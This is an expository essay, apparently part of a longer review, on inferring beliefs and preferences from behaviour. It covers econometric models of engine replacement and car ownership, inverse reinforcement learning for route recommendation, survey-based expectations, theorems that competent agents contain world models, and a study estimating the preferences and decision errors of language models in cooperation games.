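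A player may also serve in a weaker direction now so that the receiver cannot prepare for the stronger one later. Because the method takes the receiver's behaviour as given, this sensible choice can look like a false belief. Anderson and colleagues partly answer this by constructing less predictable strategies that still win significantly more games. They don't rule out that players care about effort or style. One test would be to show players their own results. Players with false beliefs should then change their serves, while those who were saving their strength would have no reason to.

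Rust argued that Zurcher's expectations could be trusted because Zurcher had long experience and good reason to get things right. Elite tennis players also have both, so if Anderson and colleagues are right about them, experience is weaker support for rational expectations than it seems.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

In the softmax model, a reward equal to the logarithm of each choice probability always fits perfectly, as it did for the rat pressing levers. But Rawat and Rust point out that predictions made with this reward can still be wrong.

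A hypothetical bus company has engines that are either fresh or worn. An engine that is kept is worn the next month, and one that is replaced is fresh. Running a worn engine costs 2 more per month than running a fresh one, a replacement costs 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. An economist who knows only the manager's choice probabilities uses their logarithms as the rewards. The table compares the economist's prediction with the true chance that the manager replaces a worn engine.

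| | True costs | Logarithm of the choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 55% | 55% |
| A tax of 1 on each replacement | 37% | 37% |
| More durable engines: a kept fresh engine stays fresh half the time | 66% | 55% |

The economist predicts the effect of the tax exactly, because it changes the reward by a known amount, as the rat's bonus did. But he fails to predict the effect of making engines more durable. Under the logarithmic reward, a fresh engine is worth no more than a worn one, including the current month's reward, so he expects the manager not to care how long engines stay fresh. The real manager replaces worn engines more often because new ones now last longer.

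Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied which predictions hold for every reward that fits the record. According to Rawat and Rust, they concluded that important classes of predictions do, although others can change with the assumption used to pick out one reward. The prediction about the tax is a simple example of the first kind, and the prediction about the change in durability is an example of the second.

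The size of the tax must be known in the same units as the reward. A subsidy that covered half of all running costs would not meet this condition, because different rewards that fit the record imply different running costs. The discount factor must also be known. Rust calculated how many engines Zurcher would buy at different prices, using discount factors of 0.9999 and 0. The predictions agreed at the price Zurcher paid but diverged at higher and lower prices. Past prices had varied too little to show which set of predictions was right.

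### Taxes, stories and routes

Gillingham and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because Denmark's car tax had also varied little. A cut in the tax on new cars changes a price by a known amount, as the tax on bus engines does. But it also affects the prices of used cars, and the cost of a higher fuel tax to an owner depends on how far she drives. Gillingham and colleagues therefore modelled the whole market in which people own and trade cars.

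If the model is wrong, a reform it predicts will raise revenue and cut emissions could do neither. A mistake about beliefs could also lead the government to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose many people keep old cars because they underestimate how soon the cars will break down. An economist who assumed rational expectations would attribute this to a taste for old cars or a reluctance to spend. The government might then change the tax, even though better information about repairs would have helped owners more.

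Some settings have a reasonable anchor action. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied people who pay to read serial fiction in instalments. A reader who stops for good gets no further reward from the story, so the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero and estimated the value of reading on. They predicted that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. Their estimates would be wrong if quitting at a cliffhanger bothered readers more than quitting after a dull chapter, because they would then be counting a dislike of unanswered questions as enjoyment of the next episode.

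In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. This improved the quality of recommended routes worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent. They could do this without identifying the true reward function because all shaped versions of a reward lead to the same routes while roads and traffic stay much the same. A function that confounds two reasons for liking a road can also still lead to that road being recommended to the right people.

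Drivers' reasons for choosing a route matter when conditions change. If roadworks halve the speed of a riverside road that is both fast and scenic, drivers who used it to save time will leave it, but those who came for the view may stay. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward that reproduces current routes need not give credible forecasts for a toll or a closure. Drivers also affect one another. A closure that sends thousands of cars down a quiet street makes it busy, so even someone who knew every driver's preferences would need a model of congestion. In their review, Tran and colleagues found little evidence from actual interventions of this kind.

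### Asking people what they expect

Economists can ask people what they believe instead of assuming that their beliefs are accurate. In "Measuring Expectations" (2004), Charles Manski argued for doing this with survey questions that ask for numerical probabilities, such as the per cent chance of losing one's job in the next year.

To see how an answer helps, suppose a driver is just willing to pay $100 for a policy that pays $1,000 if her car breaks down. If she thinks the chance of a breakdown is q, she gives up $100 with probability 1 − q to gain $900 with probability q. Her indifference therefore implies that a dollar is worth

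100(1 − q) ÷ 900q

times as much to her after a breakdown as it is otherwise. Without q, the economist can't say whether she fears breakdowns or merely expects them. If she reports 5 per cent, a dollar is worth about 2.1 times as much to her after a breakdown.

Errors in the answer cause errors in the estimate. People often round probabilities to multiples of 5 or 10. If the driver thinks the chance is 5 per cent but says 10, a dollar seems to be worth the same to her with or without a breakdown. Some people say "50 per cent" to mean that they have no idea. If the driver did this, a dollar would seem to be worth only a ninth as much to her after a breakdown. Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) proposed treating a rounded answer as a range, with a width inferred from how the person answers other questions. A range from 5 to 10 per cent would put the value of a dollar to the driver after a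 breakdown between 1 and 2.1 times its usual value, so her utility would be partially identified.

People may also report beliefs other than the ones they act on. Paying them for accuracy doesn't reliably fix this, as the case of Mr Smith showed, though Tsakas's proxy method may help. Surveys are also incomplete, because a model of sequential choice requires a probability for every consequence of every action in every situation, and nobody will answer that many questions. Economists have to fill in the rest with assumptions, though these can be weaker than the assumption that every belief is correct.

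Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar (2015) asked students at New York University what they expected to earn with different degrees and how likely they were to choose each subject. They then told the students what graduates actually earned and asked again. This new information played much the same role as the trusted forecast in the umbrella example. A student who loves economics may also expect it to pay well, so in a single survey her love of the subject can look like an interest in money. By comparing each student's answers before and after the news, Wiswall and Zafar could hold her tastes fixed while her beliefs changed. They found that expected earnings mattered, but differences in taste mattered more. The comparison assumes that the news didn't change what students enjoy, and that their stated chances of choosing a subject match what they would actually do.

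## Artificial agents whose goals or construction are known

Researchers can often check whether an inference from an artificial agent's behaviour was right. They can't do this for an economist's estimate of what a driver believes about breakdowns, because nobody can look up the driver's real beliefs. With a robot, researchers can set the goal instead of inferring it, and they can test the robot's surroundings to learn the true transition law. If they built the robot, they may also be able to read its model of the world directly.

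Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a policy and a transition law. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of recovering the transition law when the policy and a set of goals are given. It proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can compute an approximate transition law from its policy alone.

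### Agents that accept many goals

The theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and a fixed transition law. The agent always sees which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other. Its policy gives an action for every goal and every history of events.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain situation or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A researcher can combine these into a sequence and join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a repair step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

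An agent has a *failure rate* of δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would complete a task 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 completes it at least 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume this level of competence and a policy that never randomizes, but they don't assume the agent obeys anything like Savage's conditions.

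### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose a robot is in the rat's two-chamber box, and the "switch" lever in chamber 1 takes it to chamber 2 on only 70 per cent of presses and otherwise leaves it where it is. To recover this figure from the robot's choices, an observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it presses "stay" first, the "switch" lever in chamber 1 must then work at most k times in ten attempts. If it presses "switch" first, that lever must then work more than k times in ten. The first press commits the robot to one of these alternatives and doesn't count as one of the ten attempts.

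The observer repeats the question for each k from 0 to 10. The table shows what the robot does around the point where its answer changes.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First press, failure rate 0 | First press, failure rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | "Switch" | "Switch" |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | "Switch" | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | "Stay" | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | "Stay" | "Stay" |

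The best possible robot changes its first press at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives the right answer, 0.7. Any robot with a failure rate of up to 0.37 must change at the same point. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could first press "stay" at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

Savage measured a belief about rain by comparing rain with sequences of coin tosses. Here the repeated attempts replace the coin tosses, and the observer doesn't need any event whose probability is already known.

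For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first press adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.20, which is twice the largest error the table allows. With 1,000 attempts (a depth of 2,001), the bound falls to 0.02.

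The method can fail to detect rare events. With 100 attempts, even a perfectly competent robot makes the same choices for a lever that never works as for one that works 0.6 per cent of the time. In both cases, getting no successes is more likely than getting at least one, so the robot presses "stay" first for every k.

The theorem also depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate goals puts no limits on any transition probability. If such a robot must be in chamber 2 at the next step, it presses the lever that is more likely to take it there. Its choice shows that this lever works at least as often as the other, but not how often either works. Both might work equally often, at any rate from never to always, since either press would then be optimal. An observer who already knew how often one lever works could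 use that lever as Anscombe and Aumann used their roulette wheel, but couldn't learn that rate from the policy.

### A test with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. In this version the agent might choose between ten successes in a row and k failures in a row. For the unreliable lever, ten successes have a chance of 2.8 per cent, two failures 9 per cent and three failures 2.7 per cent. The robot therefore chooses the failures when k = 2 and the successes when k = 3, from which the observer infers that the lever works about 72 per cent of the time.

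Each agent first moved at random, estimated the transition probabilities from what happened, and then used its estimates to plan. The recovery program received only the agent's choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
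| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well, because the more experienced agents had low average failure rates.

Deeper goals soon stop helping, probably because the agents' own beliefs are inaccurate. If an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of situation and action equally often, and each possible outcome has a 20 per cent chance, its estimates of these probabilities would be wrong by about 0.07 on average after 2,000 steps and about 0.03 after 10,000. These figures are close to the errors in the last column. If so, the program recovered the agents' beliefs about as well as anyone could, but those beliefs were inaccurate.

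The agents all planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal such a model. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that competent agents must contain a model even if they were trained without one.

### What kind of belief this is

The theorem recovers the true transition law, which differs from a belief if beliefs can be false. It equates the two by assuming that the robot is competent. Suppose the robot thinks the lever works only 40 per cent of the time. It first presses "stay" at k = 4, so it aims for at most four successes. That outcome has a 5 per cent chance, while the alternative has a 95 per cent chance. The robot's failure rate is therefore at least 0.95, and an observer who assumed a failure rate of 0.5 would have ruled this robot out.

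Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent according to its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure recovers the agent's model, with the same error bound. The observer infers a belief of 0.4 from this robot's choices, and a few hundred presses of the lever show that the belief is false. Rust had neither kind of evidence about the breakdowns of Zurcher's buses.

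The recovered belief is implicit in the policy. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. A robot that looked up every answer in a table would pass the same test, since the table would have to contain the lever's reliability in some form. We still learn more about an agent from this result than from a representation theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that such a theorem lets one attribute beliefs and utilities even to a robot that presses levers at random and has learned nothing about them.

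The method doesn't work if the observer only watches one agent pursue one unknown goal. If "stay" is no better, a robot that always heads for chamber 2 presses "switch" in chamber 1 whether the lever works 70 per cent of the time or 10. Knowing the goal may not be enough either, as the example of tennis servers' beliefs illustrated. Richens and colleagues get further because they can give their agent any goal and query it as often as they like.

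The agent must also want only what it has been told to want. Suppose the robot likes pressing "stay" first enough to give up 40 percentage points of its chance of success. It now changes its answer at k = 6, and the observer infers that the lever works 60 per cent of the time. If the observer swaps the roles of the two levers in the question, the robot changes its answer at k = 8 and the estimate is 80 per cent. It is worth asking both ways because the difference between the estimates reveals the robot's preference.

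### Agents that randomize or see only part of their surroundings

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because a robot can have a failure rate of no more than 0.5 on these goals without knowing anything about how often the lever works. It could toss a coin to decide its first press and then pursue the matching alternative. It would succeed half the time whatever k is, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot.

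Below that limit, the observer looks for the k at which the probability of pressing "stay" first passes one half. With n attempts, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L ÷ n) + 2L ÷ (3n) + 1 ÷ n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ)].

For the 70 per cent lever, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 1,000 attempts, this comes to 0.020, compared with 0.015 for an agent that doesn't randomize. Randomizing makes the belief a little harder to infer, but an observer can still infer it.

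Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must be good at. The question about at most or more than six successes joins 1,024 sequences with "or", one for each possible order of ten successes and failures. Goals that join only two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. A further extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues had left this case open because it was unclear what such an agent would have to learn about what it can't see.

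### Whether a competent agent must know everything

Probably no real agent is competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that does errands on websites. Its success may depend on a few steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. The program can be badly wrong about the rest of the site and still succeed.

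If an imperfect agent never randomizes and considers only the current situation and the goal, its failure rate provably can't stay below a fixed level at every depth. For any failure rate below 100%, some sufficiently deep goal makes the agent fail at least that often.

This result is compatible with that of Richens and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent is competent at goals up to some fixed depth, while Lu and colleagues let the depth grow without limit. An agent can be competent at all goals of depth 20 and incompetent at some of depth 2,000.

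The newer result does weaken one remark in the earlier paper, which is that for any failure rate below 1, goals of sufficient depth make the recovered model as accurate as one likes. That requires the failure rate to stay put while the goals get deeper. Suppose instead that every extra sub-goal costs a robot 1 per cent of its chance of success relative to the best robot. For the 70 per cent lever, the bound of Richens and colleagues then gives:

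| Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19% | 0.16 |
| 101 | 64% | 0.11 |
| 501 | 99.3% | 0.36 |

The guarantee is tightest at a depth of about 100. The observer learns less from deeper questions because the robot is too unreliable to answer them.

Lu and colleagues propose to examine one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition. For the lever, the robot might choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. If its failure rate on these goals is below one half, the error in the estimate is at most

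1 ÷ [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 2δ).

With a failure rate of 0.1 and ten attempts, the new bound limits the error for our lever to 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the earlier bound. With 1,000 attempts the earlier bound is tighter, at 0.015 against 0.027, because the last term of the new bound doesn't shrink as n grows. The new bound is therefore more useful for agents that do well only over short horizons.

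The procedure needs the true transition probability as an input. It infers a range of probabilities from the robot's choices and certifies the transition if the true value lies within that range. A robot that thinks the lever works 40 per cent of the time would fail, because the range inferred from its choices with ten attempts would lie below 0.5. An engineer who knows the environment can use the procedure to find out which parts of it the agent has understood, but not to learn about an environment that nobody has measured.

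The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof requires competence only at a small set of goals, not at every goal of a given depth. On both accounts, an agent's competence at goals that depend on a transition reveals what it believes about that transition. Its policy may not determine its beliefs about transitions that don't matter for any goal it is competent at.

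### Values and mistakes in language models

If a robot has been assigned a goal, an observer has to infer only its beliefs. Language models are programs that produce text and increasingly act on people's behalf. They present the opposite problem, because researchers can tell them how a situation works but can't be sure what they will try to achieve in it. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to infer both the preferences of three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) and the mistakes the models make in acting on those preferences.

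Each model played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In every round, both players received ten tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that lowered the giver's earnings but raised the players' combined earnings, at least when tokens were worth the same to both. In the collective-risk game, contributions that fell short of a threshold could trigger a loss for both players. In the third game, the players drew on a shared resource that could collapse. The instructions also described how each choice affected the environment, but this effect never changed anyone's earnings.

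The researchers told the model exactly what rule its partner would follow. If the model accepts this, its beliefs about the partner's behaviour are fixed, so a low contribution can't be due to a mistaken belief that the partner will contribute nothing.

They assumed that the model values an outcome, up to a constant factor, at

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is its own earnings, Y its partner's and E the effect on the environment. The share a measures altruism, and q is positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who likes it. The sizes of m, q and e add up to one, a normalization that removes the usual trade-off between stronger preferences and more consistent choice.

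Five further numbers describe how the player departs from perfect choice:

- how consistently it takes the better action
- its discount factor
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- its tendency to repeat its last action
- how often it picks at random

Varying the games helps separate the motives. If a contributed token returns 0.6 to the giver and brings the partner 0.8, a player who cares only about the two players' earnings should contribute if a is above one third. Other returns change this threshold. In some versions, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment led to opposite choices. For each game, the researchers used 500 scenarios and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how much the choices varied.

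Some ambiguity remains. A player that never looks ahead fits a discount factor of 0 just as well as a 100 per cent chance of planning one round ahead. More seriously, a low contribution in an early round could reflect either little concern for others or a failure to see later benefits. Abels and colleagues used Bayesian inference with priors that favour far-sighted, consistent choice, so when the data fit both explanations, their method will tend to attribute odd behaviour to preferences. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from mistakes.

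### Instructions as a check

Abels and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right preferences by instructing the models to adopt 24 characters, 23 of which had definite target weights. One character cared only about the environment, for example, and another cared equally about its own and other people's earnings. The correlation between the targets and the inferred weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the shared-resource game.

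Extreme characters were easy to identify. Those told to care only about increasing inequality had an average inferred weight of −0.988, against a target of −1, and those told to care only about reducing it averaged 0.982, against a target of 1. Intermediate characters were harder to tell apart, as target weights of one third and one half on earnings gave average estimates of 0.471 and 0.484. The character meant to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.423 in the shared-resource game.

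A model may not follow its instructions, so a target weight isn't a known goal in the way a robot's assigned goal is. When the estimated weight differs from the target, either the model has departed from its instructions or the estimate is wrong. Abels and colleagues found that the inferred weights predicted choices in new scenarios of the same game better than the targets did, even after they refitted the five error parameters for use with the targets. This suggests that many of the departures are systematic. But free weights could also improve predictions by compensating for a motive that the utility function leaves out.

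Simulated players would help to settle this, because their weights and errors would be known exactly. If the method also confused weights of one third and one half in simulated players, the problem would be in the method or the games, not the language models. Abels and colleagues report no such test, but Poschl ran a check of this kind on his models of active inference.

### Predicting behaviour in other tasks

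Abels and colleagues also gave each language model 15 tests of the kind that economists use to measure preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and a stranger. When not assigned a character to play, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings, and a high weight to the environment. But in the games, the inferred altruism of all three was close to zero. In the final rounds of every game, the models earned more for themselves than the test estimates predicted. Short-sightedness can't explain this gap, because nothing comes after the final round.

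Estimates from one game predicted choices in another better than assuming a player who acts perfectly on its instructions. The researchers carried over the weights and error parameters without refitting. The transferred estimates predicted the chosen number at least as often as that assumption did, except in transfers to the shared-resource game for Qwen and from that game to the public goods game for Muse. The collective-risk game was the best source of predictions for the other two games, for all three models and on every measure.

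The perfect player is a fairly easy baseline to beat on some measures, because it gives almost no probability to any action but the best and scores very badly whenever the model does something else. The transferred estimates also predicted consequences less reliably than choices. Every estimate transferred from the shared-resource game to the public goods game predicted the resulting earnings and environmental effects less accurately than the perfect player did.

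The inferred preferences have some predictive value in new tasks, at least when the tasks involve the same kinds of outcome and the partner's rule is known. Because the weights and the error parameters were transferred together, successful predictions don't show that the weights alone are correct. Each game and each character had only one wording. Changing the wording but not the payoffs would test whether the weights describe what the model values or how it responds to a particular text.
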